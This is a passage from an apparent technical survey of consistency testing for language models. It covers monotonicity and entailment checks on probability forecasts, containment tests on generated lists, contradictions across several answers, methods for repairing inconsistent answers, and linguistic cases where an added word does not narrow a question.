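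Random variation between replies could explain some of the violations. Fluri and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times in identical words. The answers differed by more than 0.2 in 6% of cases, compared with about 30% for four paraphrases. This is good evidence that the wording mattered when the probabilities should have been equal. It is less informative about the series, where the true values for neighbouring years may be so close that a little randomness could reverse their order. For a few series, they plotted six GPT-4 answers for each year. In some of these plots a correctly ordered line could pass through the range of answers, but in at least one it could not.

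Fluri and colleagues also tested chess programs, but only with equality relations. For example, a position and its mirror image with the colours swapped should get the same evaluation. Their legal tests included a directional relation. They took the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and made five worse versions of each, for instance with an extra conviction, and five better ones. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether each suspect should get bail. At temperature 0, its decisions moved in the wrong direction in 78 cases (5%), though most of these involved the answer "undecided" and only ten were switches between yes and no.

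The relation in the bail test is a norm, so releasing the suspect with the longer record would be hard to defend but not logically impossible. Fluri and colleagues chose to ask about bail partly for this reason. The data came from research on predicting reoffending, and they thought it conceivable that, beyond some point, one more crime on the record makes reoffending less likely.

### Writing pairs of forecasting questions

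Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated this kind of test and applied it directly to probabilities. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 from a larger set that language models wrote from news articles. All the questions had known outcomes, so they could also be used to measure accuracy.

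For the entailment check, GPT-4o read a question P and wrote a question Q whose answer must be yes whenever P's is. A second call to GPT-4o checked for mistakes, with instructions to reject Q if it was equivalent to P, merely vaguer, or implied by P only under an extra assumption. In one example from the instructions, P is "Will at least 50 percent of the world's population live in Asia by 2050?" and Q asks whether Asia will have at least 3 billion residents, which follows only if the world's population is at least 6 billion. In an acceptable pair, P asks whether an epidemic will infect more than 15 people per 100,000, and Q asks whether it will infect more than 10.

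The instructions list the inference from "A computer can receive emails" to "A computer is connected to the internet" as valid, but this is doubtful because an office network can deliver email without an internet connection.

Newer models seem to write such questions well. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write chains of questions in which each event entails the next, such as a candidate winning by at least 5% of the vote and by at least 1%. A model acting as judge approved 1,562 of the 1,587 chains, and Yuan and colleagues found no mistakes in the 50 approved chains they read. Fifty chains are too few to rule out an error rate of up to about 6%, which would matter if real violations were rare.

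### Measuring the size of a violation

Forecasts vary a little from run to run, so Paleka and colleagues wanted a measure that grows with the violation instead of a pass or fail. The raw gap F(P) − F(Q) is not ideal because it ignores relative size. The gap is 10 percentage points whether someone gives 12% to the narrower event and 2% to the broader one, or 30% and 20%. The first mistake is worse, because 12 is six times as large as 2, while 30 is only 1.5 times as large as 20.

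Their frequentist metric compares the gap with the amount of random error that a careful forecaster might make. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the future n times and reports how often an event happens. If its true probability is p, the reported share has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards 0 and 1. For two independent estimates, the variances add up. When F(P) exceeds F(Q), the metric is therefore

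v = (F(P) − F(Q)) / √(F(P)(1 − F(P)) + F(Q)(1 − F(Q)) + β),

and otherwise it is 0. The constant β is 0.001 and prevents division by zero. The two pairs above give these values:

- 0.30 and 0.20: v = 0.10 / √(0.21 + 0.16 + 0.001) ≈ 0.16
- 0.12 and 0.02: v = 0.10 / √(0.1056 + 0.0196 + 0.001) ≈ 0.28

Paleka and colleagues count a violation when v is above 0.129, which corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster who runs 400 simulations. Both earlier pairs exceed this threshold. The pair 0.59 and 0.50 would pass, while 0.04 and 0.01 would fail.

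The imaginary forecaster runs new simulations for each question. A forecaster who used the same 400 runs for both could never break the rule, because Q would happen in every run where P happened. The threshold thus allows for a kind of error that a forecaster could avoid by considering the two questions together.

The arbitrage metric measures how much money someone could make by betting against the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, at a price equal to its probability. Say P entails Q, but the forecaster prices P at $0.30 and Q at $0.20. A trader who sells the forecaster a P ticket and buys a Q ticket makes at least $0.10 whatever happens. If both events happen, the trader owes $1 and receives $1. If neither happens, no more money changes hands, and if only Q happens, the trader gains another $1.

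If prices were fixed, the trader could repeat this forever, and every violation would yield infinite profit. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume that prices move as the trader buys and sells. Moving the price of an event from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

For an entailment pair in the wrong order, the trader's best plan is to move both prices to the same value in between. For 0.30 and 0.20 this value is about 0.247. If both events happen, the trader loses 0.196 on P and gains 0.210 on Q, and if neither happens, the trader gains 0.073 on P and loses 0.060 on Q. Either way the profit is about 0.013, and it is much higher if only Q happens. In general the guaranteed profit is

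−2 log(√(F(P)F(Q)) + √((1 − F(P))(1 − F(Q)))).

Paleka and colleagues derive this formula for paraphrases, which should have equal probabilities. It also works here because the only additional outcome is Q without P, and the trader does better in that case. For 0.12 and 0.02 the formula gives about 0.045, more than three times its value for 0.30 and 0.20. The threshold for a violation is 0.01.

### How often models break the rule

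Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, some both with and without written reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length, broke the entailment rule in 27% of the pairs based on market questions and 18% of those based on news, by the arbitrage metric. It did far worse on equality relations. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite did not add up to 1 in more than half of the pairs, and its answers to paraphrases differed about as often. Entailment pairs are easier to pass because only errors in one direction count and the true probabilities may be far apart.

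Another 3,000 tests covered events up to 2028, for which no benchmark could have reference answers yet. GPT-4o broke the entailment rule in 7% of these pairs.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, like the trader's bets above. The models received 60 days of a stock's returns and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Some ranges overlapped, and some contained others, giving 14 events for each stock and day. The models answered each question in a separate session.

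Andrews and Sarkar kept the prices fixed but limited the total stake to $1. Under this rule, the guaranteed profit equals the smallest x for which the whole set can be made consistent by changing each probability by at most x. An entailment pair with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20 gives an x of 0.05, as does one with 0.12 and 0.02, so this measure doesn't give extra weight to errors near zero.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the forecasts consistent would require changing them by up to 0.2 percentage points for the first model and 20 for the second. These figures cover every rule of probability, so they don't measure how often a model broke the entailment rule. In one set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. A monotonicity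 test would pass these answers because the combined range has the larger probability, even though the two parts add up to 0.7833 rather than 0.8167.

Further experiments suggest that randomness explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Asking about all 14 events in one query nearly eliminated the inconsistency. Irrelevant remarks made it much worse, in some cases roughly tenfold. One of the most harmful was a note from the user guessing that "the probability is around 70%". If such a note pulls every answer towards 70%, the probabilities of an event and its opposite will add up to more than 100%. But it would not reverse the order of an entailment pair, because both probabilities would move towards the same number.

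The model's forecasts were also less consistent for the distant future, where nobody can yet check them against outcomes. The average profit was three to four times as high for a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead as for the next day's return.

### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who answers 50% to every question never breaks the entailment rule. But more consistent forecasters may still tend to be more accurate in practice. If so, a tester could use consistency to compare forecasters before the outcomes are known.

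The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Paleka and colleagues calculated how strongly each check correlated with the Brier score across their forecasters. A positive number means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. These are the results for the frequentist metric:

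| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P entails Q | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Limits on F(P and Q) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Limits on F(P or Q) | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The entailment check was a weak guide to forecasting accuracy. Paleka and colleagues point out that better models tend to be better at everything, and for comparison they correlated the Brier score with the models' error rates on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The correlations were 0.55 for market questions and 0.38 for news questions, slightly stronger than those for the entailment check. With at most 14 forecasters, a correlation of about 0.5 could also be due to chance.

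The limits on "P and Q" did better. They include the conjunction rule and a lower limit, F(P) + F(Q) − 1. The strongest single check used a conditional probability, which requires the forecaster to combine three estimates correctly.

Andrews and Sarkar found a closer link, with a correlation of 0.91 between the rankings of their 15 models by consistency and by Brier score. The Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may have seen the relevant share prices in training, which would have improved their accuracy. General ability could also explain part of the correlation.

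### Making forecasts consistent

If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, correcting the inconsistency might improve their forecasts. Yuan and colleagues use an example to show why this is difficult. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. One remedy is to move both forecasts to 45%, the closest pair that satisfies monotonicity. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse.

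The correction always reduces the sum of the pair's squared errors. If the forecasts are m + d for the narrower event and m − d for the broader one, the correction replaces both with m. The sum then falls by 2d² if both events happen or neither does, and by 2d + 2d² if only the broader one happens. In the example, d is 0.05. The improvement is guaranteed only for the sum, so a user who cares about one of the two questions may end up with a worse forecast.

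Paleka and colleagues saw this in practice. They built a forecaster that generated a related question, adjusted the two probabilities until they were consistent, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. They could repeat the process by treating the adjusted forecasts as new starting points. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on news questions after four rounds:

| Relation enforced | Entailment violations | Violations of the limits on "P and Q" | Brier score |
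|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 20% | 0.185 |
| F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 3% | 65% | 0.201 |
| Equal answers to paraphrases | 2% | 12% | 0.175 |
| Both | 0% | 39% | 0.202 |

Entailment violations fell in every case, although none of these versions enforced the entailment rule. Accuracy improved only when the paraphrase relation was enforced alone, and enforcing consistency between the forecasts for an event and its opposite more than tripled violations of the limits on "P and Q". Fluri and colleagues had found a similar trade-off with GPT-4. When they told it to consider the opposite of each question, strong violations between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

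Yuan and colleagues improved both consistency and accuracy by using the forecaster's reasoning as well as its numbers. GPT-5.1 searched the web and answered each question separately. A smaller model, which they had trained for the purpose, then read the answers and reasoning for a whole group of related questions and revised the forecasts. They compared this method with simpler ones on 1,587 questions that were newer than either model's training data:

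| Method | Change in monotonicity violations | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −100% | −2.8% |
| Combine ten runs of the same question | −53% | −6.6% |
| Revision by a model without special training | −100% | +4.0% |
| Revision by the trained model | −83% | −9.3% |

The two methods that removed every violation helped accuracy least, and one of them reduced it. Combining ten runs achieved about two-thirds of the trained model's accuracy gain without using any logical relation between questions. The training also rewarded accuracy directly, so the trained model may have learned to correct errors unrelated to consistency. When Yuan and colleagues withheld GPT-5.1's reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%, about the same as the gain from moving to the nearest consistent forecasts.

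## Tests on lists, counts and yes/no answers

If someone asks a language model for all the countries of South America, and separately for all the landlocked ones, every country in the second answer should appear in the first. This check is the closest counterpart to Pinolo's comparison of rows in two SQL results.

Call the broad answer A and the narrow answer A′. The violation share is

|A′ ∖ A| / |A′|,

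where A′ ∖ A is the set of items in the narrow answer that are missing from the broad one. South America has 12 sovereign states, and only Bolivia and Paraguay have no coast. If a model leaves Paraguay out of its first list but names both countries in its second, the violation share is ½. An empty narrow list always passes, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

Each item that is in the narrow list A′ but not in the broad list A is either a false item in A′ or an omission from A, so the two lists contain at least |A′ ∖ A| errors between them.

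A simpler test compares only the lengths and requires |A′| ≤ |A|. The tester doesn't have to match names, and the test also works when the question is "How many?" and the answer is a number. But it would miss the error about Paraguay, since 2 is less than 11. A tester can catch some further errors by asking for both the number and the list, because a count of 12 countries is inconsistent with a list of 11.

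### Incomplete lists

A model can fail the containment test without ever naming a wrong item. Suppose the broad list includes each true item with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the narrow list is complete and correct, with five items. The broad list contains all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so two-thirds of such pairs violate the relation. In general, if the broad list includes each true item with probability r, a correct narrow list of k items passes with probability rᵏ:

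| Items in the narrow list | r = 0.80 | r = 0.95 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 82% |

Two testers who use narrow lists of different lengths can therefore get very different pass rates for the same model. The average violation share doesn't depend on list length. With r = 0.8, each item in the narrow list has a 20% chance of being missing from the broad one, so the share averages 20%. If the narrow lists are reliable, and their items are about as easy to recall as the rest, this average estimates how much the broad lists leave out, without a reference answer.

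Omissions in the narrow list make the test easier to pass. If the narrow list also includes each of its five true items with probability 0.8, the pass rate rises from 33% to (1 − 0.8 × 0.2)⁵, or about 42%, although the answers are worse. Omissions hardly affect the count test. If the complete broad list has 12 items, the count falls below five only if the model omits at least eight of them, which happens about 6 times in 10,000.

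Real omissions are unlikely to be independent. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 small models on 3,000 factual questions, asked both singly and in groups of five. Checked against reference answers, a model was right both times or wrong both times on 73–78% of the questions. Within a group, accuracy fell from 51% on the first question to 30% on the fifth, so a long list may also get worse towards the end. Errors also came in runs, with the next answer right 57% of the time after four correct answers but only 24% of the time after three wrong ones. Part of this pattern probably comes from the topics, because half of them were taken from Wikipedia's least-viewed pages, on which a model may have almost no information.

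If omissions also cluster by topic, more pairs will pass. Suppose half of the broad lists are complete and the other half include each true item with probability 0.6. The average is still 0.8, but a correct narrow list of five now passes 54% of the time instead of 33%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models are much worse at listing items than at judging them one at a time. In one experiment, they showed a model 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". The model either judged whether a given word satisfied the rule or wrote out all the words that did. The score for a list L, when the true set is T, was

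F1 = 2|L ∩ T| / (|L| + |T|),

which is 1 for a perfect list and falls with both omissions and false items. Across four Qwen2.5 models, from the smallest to the largest, the score for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and the score for listing from 0.26 to 0.48. Most of the errors in the lists were omissions.

Those models had to answer without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 was allowed to reason, its gap between judging and listing shrank from 0.26 to 0.01. But a spelling rule is an easy case because the model can check each of the 15 words in turn, whereas it has no such list to check when asked to name every bridge over the Danube.

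Omissions are also hard to spot. Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists and asked models to review them, and the models detected false items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Part of that difference came from false alarms. After subtracting the rate at which models objected to error-free lists, the detection rates were about 30% for false items and 9% for missing ones. Nothing in a list marks where an item is missing, so the containment test helps by giving the tester a specific item to check.

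An omission is an error only if the question asked for everything. In comparing two answers, *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) allows one to be a subset of the other unless the question requests a set number of items or "all" of them. A tester should therefore put "all" in both questions.

### Matching names

To compare two lists, a program has to recognise that "Ivory Coast" and "Côte d'Ivoire" are the same country. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a benchmark that includes list questions, describes a procedure for this. A program splits each reply at commas, semicolons and line breaks, strips the bullet points and removes duplicates. It then standardises capitals, spacing and final punctuation and looks for exact matches. A language model judges only the unmatched items, with instructions to reject a match if unsure.

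An instruction to reject doubtful matches suits a benchmark, which compares a reply with a reference answer and should not give credit for a doubtful item. In a containment test, each rejected match counts as a violation, so the same instruction can cause false alarms. A tester who wants few false alarms should accept doubtful matches or set them aside for a person to check.

*KnowledgeBerg* also pairs each item with at most one item in the other list, which is right for counting but too strict for checking containment. If the narrow list has both "Burma" and "Myanmar" and the broad list has only "Myanmar", one name is left over and looks like a violation. Merging aliases within each list before pairing solves this. Splitting lists at commas can also cause errors, since it turns "Congo, Democratic Republic of the" into two items, one of which names a different country. Asking for one item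 per line avoids this, and for countries a tester can ask for standard two-letter codes.

A language model can make mistakes when asked whether each item of one list appears in the other. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven models more than 60 million questions about lists of three or four items, such as "Is apple an element of the set {pear, plum, apple, raspberry}?", and varied the wording and the order of the items. Accuracy averaged 98.6%, ranging from 94.7% for the smallest model to 99.9% for the best.

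The experiment tests equality relations, since neither the order nor the wording should affect the answer, but both did. For example, Llama-3.3-70B correctly denied that "East" was in the list "Hearts, Clubs, Spades" but answered incorrectly when "Spades" came before "Clubs". Five of the seven models were also more likely to accept an absent item if it was related to the others, such as the fourth suit of cards. In a containment test, nearly every absent item is related to the rest, so a model used for the comparison would tend to miss violations. An ordinary program makes no such mistakes once the names are in a standard form.

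### Containment and other relations between lists

Few papers report the violation share for language models. *Extracting Abstraction Dimensions by Identifying Syntax Pattern from Texts* (2025) states the containment rule as a theorem, but the proof assumes that both answers come from the same fixed collection of sentences, whereas a language model generates each list anew.

*Generation Space Size* (2025) comes close to a count test. It concerns the number of different replies that would satisfy a prompt. Adding a requirement to the prompt reduces that number, and joining the prompt to another task with "or" increases it. The experiments test whether a score meant to reflect the number moves in the right direction, but not whether replies to the narrower prompt would also be acceptable for the broader one.

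The design is still useful for testing lists. Each group has 15 prompts, and in 50 of the 105 possible pairs one prompt is broader than the other. Combining four parts in every possible way gives these numbers. A tester could combine four conditions in the same way to write 15 list questions and get 50 containment tests from 15 replies.

Lists can also be related by equivalence, disjointness or partition:

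- Equivalence: "landlocked countries" and "countries without a sea coast" should produce the same list.
- Disjointness: no country should appear among both the landlocked and the coastal ones.
- Partition: the landlocked and coastal lists together should make up the full list, as in TLP's test for databases.

Omissions affect these relations differently. If two equivalent questions each have five true answers, and each list includes each answer with probability 0.8, the lists are identical only about 15% of the time. Omissions cannot break disjointness, because leaving an item out cannot create an overlap. If a model puts Peru in two lists that should be disjoint, Peru must be wrong in at least one of them. A tester can use disjointness to look for false items and containment to look mainly for omissions.

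A class hierarchy makes it easy to derive more disjointness tests from existing ones, because if two classes have no members in common, no subclass of one shares members with a subclass of the other. *Enriching Ontologies with Disjointness Axioms using Large Language Models* (2024) uses this inference to avoid asking a model redundant questions.

### Yes/no questions about classes

More evidence exists for yes/no questions. *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs* (Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024) tests nine open-weight models, all from 2022 or 2023, on 119 groups of questions generated from a small hierarchy of medical specialists in Wikidata. All the questions in a group should have the same answer, so the paper calls a group inconsistent if a model answers yes to some and no to others.

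Most groups tested equivalence, using several wordings of one question, such as "Is a surgeon a medical specialist?" and "Is every surgeon a medical specialist?" Others followed a chain of links, from orthopaedic paediatric surgeon up to medical specialist. The remaining 11 tested whether a narrower class inherits a property. If a model answers yes when asked whether the field of a surgeon is surgery and whether a paediatric surgeon is a surgeon, it should also answer yes when asked whether the field of a paediatric surgeon is surgery. This third type is the closest to a monotonicity relation, because "every" reverses order in its first argument.

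Uceda-Sosa and colleagues then repeated the test after adding the facts that models had missed to the prompt. These are the ranges across the nine models:

| Type of group | Number of groups | Inconsistent at first | Inconsistent with added facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | 96 | 4–41% | 6–14% |
| Chain of links | 12 | 17–33% | 0–25% |
| Inherited property | 11 | 36–55% | 0–27% |
| All | 119 | 9–41% | 5–14% |

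The rates for inherited properties are based on very few groups, since 36% is four of 11. Some of the answers counted as inconsistent were also defensible. When asked whether an orthopaedic paediatric surgeon is an infection control physician, one model replied that such a surgeon might work in infection control but that it was not the main field. The researchers counted this as inconsistent because the model had answered dozens of similar questions with a plain no.

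The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the second prompt contained answers to some of the questions. The models still contradicted themselves in at least 5% of the groups. In a smaller test about home loans, adding facts made three of the nine models less consistent. Mistral-7B's share of inconsistent groups, for example, rose from about 1% to 7%.

Under the existence rule, a model that answers yes to the narrower question must also answer yes to the broader one. A tendency to say yes can hide violations of this rule. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (2026) reports that many models say yes more often when the question invites agreement. If both questions end in "right?", a model may agree both times and pass. If only the narrower question ends that way, the wording alone may cause a violation. Both questions should therefore use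 the same wording apart from the restriction.

### Contradictions among three or more answers

Some contradictions appear only when a tester compares more than two answers. Suppose a model gives three answers: a train arrives at either 8 or 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives this example. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-4o scored 0.71 at detecting such contradictions when given the whole set of statements, but only 0.49 when it compared them in pairs.

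Checking pairs can also produce too many false alarms. Ten statements form 45 pairs, so a checker that wrongly objects to only 2% of consistent pairs will object to something in about 60% of consistent sets of that size. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026) notes that judgements of all the statements at once become less reliable as their number grows, while checking every possible subset would take far too long.

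Song and colleagues also asked GPT-4o groups of related questions about causes and effects. Some questions swapped a word like "more" for "less", which should reverse the answer. GPT-4o answered each question separately, and a program that applied fixed rules to the replies found only 51.1% of the groups consistent. When GPT-4o judged the consistency of its own replies, it recognised only 39% of the inconsistent groups. Its overall accuracy was 59.9%, while calling every group consistent would have scored 51.1%. A much smaller model that Song and colleagues had trained to detect contradictions recognised 55% of the inconsistent groups, with an overall accuracy of 68.7%.

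Ordering questions can produce contradictions that span three or more answers. For example, a model might say that A came before B, B before C, and C before A. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models to compare every pair in sets of historical figures, artworks, cities and states, once in each order. They then looked for the ordering that contradicted the fewest answers. The inconsistency score is the number of answers that ordering contradicts, divided by the number of pairs. Finding the true minimum is too slow for large sets, so they used an approximation that may overstate it.

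Twenty artworks form 190 pairs. DeepSeek-R1, the most consistent model on this set, scored 3.7%, or seven contradicted answers. GPT-4o scored 4.2%, o4-mini 14.7% and Llama-3-8B 23.9%. Some scores on other sets were above 80%. A model that always answered "before", whichever item came first, would score 100%, so a very high score may come from a habit of giving the same answer rather than from confusion about the dates. Asking for the dates themselves would rule out cycles, because any set of numbers can be put in order, but the dates could still be wrong.

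*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) tests whether language models contradict themselves across questions about one case file, a set of facts and rules such as a meeting schedule with limits on room capacity. The benchmark has 390 case files and 2,450 bundles of about five related questions. For each question, the model decides whether a statement follows from the file, contradicts it, or cannot be settled from it. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then checks the answers against the file and each other. The benchmark tests joint consistency, which includes entailment between two answers but is much broader. When answering without written reasoning, five open-weight models gave consistent answers to only 46–56% of the bundles.

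### Repairing inconsistent answers

When a containment test finds a violation, the tester can try to repair it by asking the model about each item that is in the narrow list but missing from the broad one. If the model confirms that Paraguay is in South America and has no coast, the tester adds it to the broad list. If the model denies either, the tester removes it from the narrow list. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* found that models were better at judging items than at listing them, which suggests that this repair could work. However, the paper also tested a related repair, in which the models generated candidates and then judged each one, and the resulting lists scored only 0.13–0.21, no better than lists written in one go.

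One possible reason is that few of the candidates belonged on the list. Suppose one candidate in 100 is correct, and the model accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the others. Then only about 8% of the accepted items are correct. Items in A′ ∖ A are probably much better candidates, since the model named them in one of its answers.

Other methods change the answers that seem least certain. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes BeliefBank, which stores a model's answers to many questions and passes them to a weighted MaxSAT solver. Each answer has a weight, and the solver looks for the set of yes/no answers that satisfies the rules while overturning answers with the lowest total weight. If a model is 90% confident that Paraguay is a landlocked country in South America and 60% confident that it is not in South America, the solver would overturn the second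 answer. If the model had been more confident in the wrong answer, the solver would have overturned the right one, and the result would have been just as consistent.

Lin and colleagues repaired orderings in two ways. One method finds an order that fits most of the answers and reverses the rest. The other gives each item a position on a line and moves the items to reduce a penalty. For each answer that i comes before j, the penalty is

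max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ),

which is zero only when j is at least one unit further along than i. To see whether this second method recovers the truth, they took the correct positions of the US states and reversed some of the comparisons at random. The method recovered almost the correct order when they had reversed only a few.

Real errors are harder to correct because they are often systematic. Many of the models got the order of western longitudes backwards, for instance treating 82° west as further west than 91° west. A model that did this every time would produce a consistent mirror image of the map, which neither method would change.

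Salla and colleagues report what repair did to accuracy. When the solver finds a contradiction, it identifies a group of answers that cannot all be true, and the model tries to revise as few of them as possible. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | Accuracy | Consistent bundles | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Majority vote of 20 answers | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
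| Solver check, "unknown" if answers clash | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and revision | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Revision raised accuracy by four or five percentage points in all five models that received the full set of tests. The majority vote was one point more accurate than revision for each model, but left far more contradictions. For a user who asks a single question, the vote is slightly better, though slower. Another table in the same paper shows a smaller rise for DeepSeek-R1, from 68% to 71%, so the size of the gain from revision is uncertain.

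A model can easily avoid contradictions by answering "unknown", which commits it to nothing. Salla and colleagues checked for this in two models and found that the share of "unknown" answers changed by at most one percentage point. The method also depends on translating each answer into logic correctly, which the model did in about 93% of 100 sampled cases.

The method in *Enriching Ontologies with Disjointness Axioms using Large Language Models* prevents contradictions among the model's answers. It works out everything that follows from the existing hierarchy and the model's earlier answers, and asks a new question only when either answer would be consistent with them. However, an early mistake may lead the method to infer wrong answers to later questions that the model would have answered correctly.

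## Where adding a condition does not narrow the answer

Adding a word to an English question does not always narrow it. Adding "stone" to "How many bridges does Budapest have?" cannot raise the correct number. Adding it to "How many lions does Budapest have?" changes the subject from animals to statues, so the correct number may well rise. If it does, a model that answers both lion questions correctly will appear to contradict itself.

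Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how often reported violations are false alarms. They manually reviewed 967 of the violations from their 560,000 tests and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was that the program had changed the input too much or too little. For example, a rule for adding spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Most of the relations were equalities, so the 62% is only a rough guide to monotonicity tests. Cho and colleagues also drew three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, which gives rare kinds of violation as much weight as common ones.

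### Words that do not pick out a subset

Most adjectives are subsective, meaning that the adjective and noun together cover a subset of what the noun covers. Pavlick and Callison-Burch, in *So-Called Non-Subsective Adjectives*, describe two kinds of exception, drawing on a 1995 paper by Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee. Privative adjectives such as "fake" and "former" exclude the noun, since a former senator is not a senator. Adjectives such as "alleged" leave the matter open. Write N for the set of things the noun covers and AN for the set that the whole phrase covers:

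| Phrase | Relation between the sets | Can the count rise? |
|---|---|---|
| red car | AN is a subset of N | no |
| former senator | AN and N have no members in common | yes |
| alleged thief | AN may lie partly outside N | yes |

An adjective can even make a noun cover more things. Pavlick and Callison-Burch (2016) point out in *Most babies are little and most problems are huge* that the possible solutions to a problem include all the actual solutions and many others. A question about the number of "possible solutions" should therefore get a larger answer than one about the number of "solutions".

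People apply these definitions loosely. In their paper on non-subsective adjectives, Pavlick and Callison-Burch collected ten sentences for each of 60 such adjectives and asked five people whether each sentence implied the same sentence without the adjective. For adjectives like "alleged", the majority said yes in 80% of cases, compared with 96% for a sample of ordinary adjectives. The rest of the sentence often explains this. For example, an investigation into someone's alleged role in a crime is also an investigation into that person's role. A tester still can't safely use "alleged" in a question that asks for a list or a count, because the test requires every alleged thief to be a thief.

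Whether an adjective narrows a noun depends on the noun as much as the adjective. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, used people's ratings of 798 phrases, which covered questions such as whether a fake watch is a watch. People usually accept that it is, but they don't accept that a counterfeit dollar bill is a dollar bill. The answer can also depend on the situation, since a fake crowd of paid actors may still be a crowd, but one of painted dummies probably isn't. Even an ordinary adjective can fail to narrow a noun it doesn't usually describe, as in "homemade cat".

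A tester therefore has to check the whole phrase, and a language model can do only part of the checking. In tests by Ross and colleagues, the best models did about as well as people when a short description of the situation settled the answer. Without a description, no model matched the spread of human ratings on more than 75% of the phrases. It is easier to avoid the problem by restricting questions with a place, a date or a measurement, such as "in Vienna" or "longer than 100 metres".

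### Questions without a fixed direction

Some questions have no fixed direction even when the added word does pick out a subset. Suppose a town has five bridges:

| Bridge | Material | Length | Age | Carries trams? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | concrete | 400 m | 20 years | no |
| B | steel | 300 m | 40 years | no |
| C | stone | 200 m | 150 years | yes |
| D | stone | 120 m | 160 years | yes |
| E | stone | 80 m | 170 years | no |

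These are the correct answers to four questions about all the bridges, and to the same questions about the stone ones:

| Question | Bridges | Stone bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Does the town have exactly three? | no | yes |
| Do most of them carry trams? | no (2 of 5) | yes (2 of 3) |
| What is their average age? | 108 years | 160 years |
| Which is the longest? | A | C |

A careless tester would report a violation in every row.

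"Exactly three" combines "at least three", which preserves order, with "not at least four", which reverses it. The tester can check "at least three" and "at least four" separately, or ask for the number.

One solution for "most" is to ask for the number of bridges that carry trams and the total number of bridges. Another is to keep "bridges" unchanged and narrow "carry trams" to "carry trams at night", because "most" preserves order in that position.

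An average can rise or fall when a condition is added, as it can in SQL, but the average for all the bridges must lie between the average for the stone ones (160 years) and the average for the others (30 years). The tester can ask for all three averages and check that the overall one is in this range. The same check works for percentages.

Adding a condition to a superlative question may change the name in the answer, but it cannot raise the maximum value. Here the greatest length falls from 400 to 200 metres. A tester who asks for the length can compare the two numbers as usual. The tester can also check the names, because if the longest bridge in the town is made of stone, it must also be the town's longest stone bridge.

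The word "only" combines two conditions, so the correct answer to "Did only Anna cross the bridge?" is yes when Anna crossed and nobody else did. If Anna crossed on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, adding "on Monday" to the question changes the correct answer from no to yes. If Anna was the only person to cross but did so on Tuesday, the same addition changes it from yes to no. The tester should ask about Anna and about everyone else separately.

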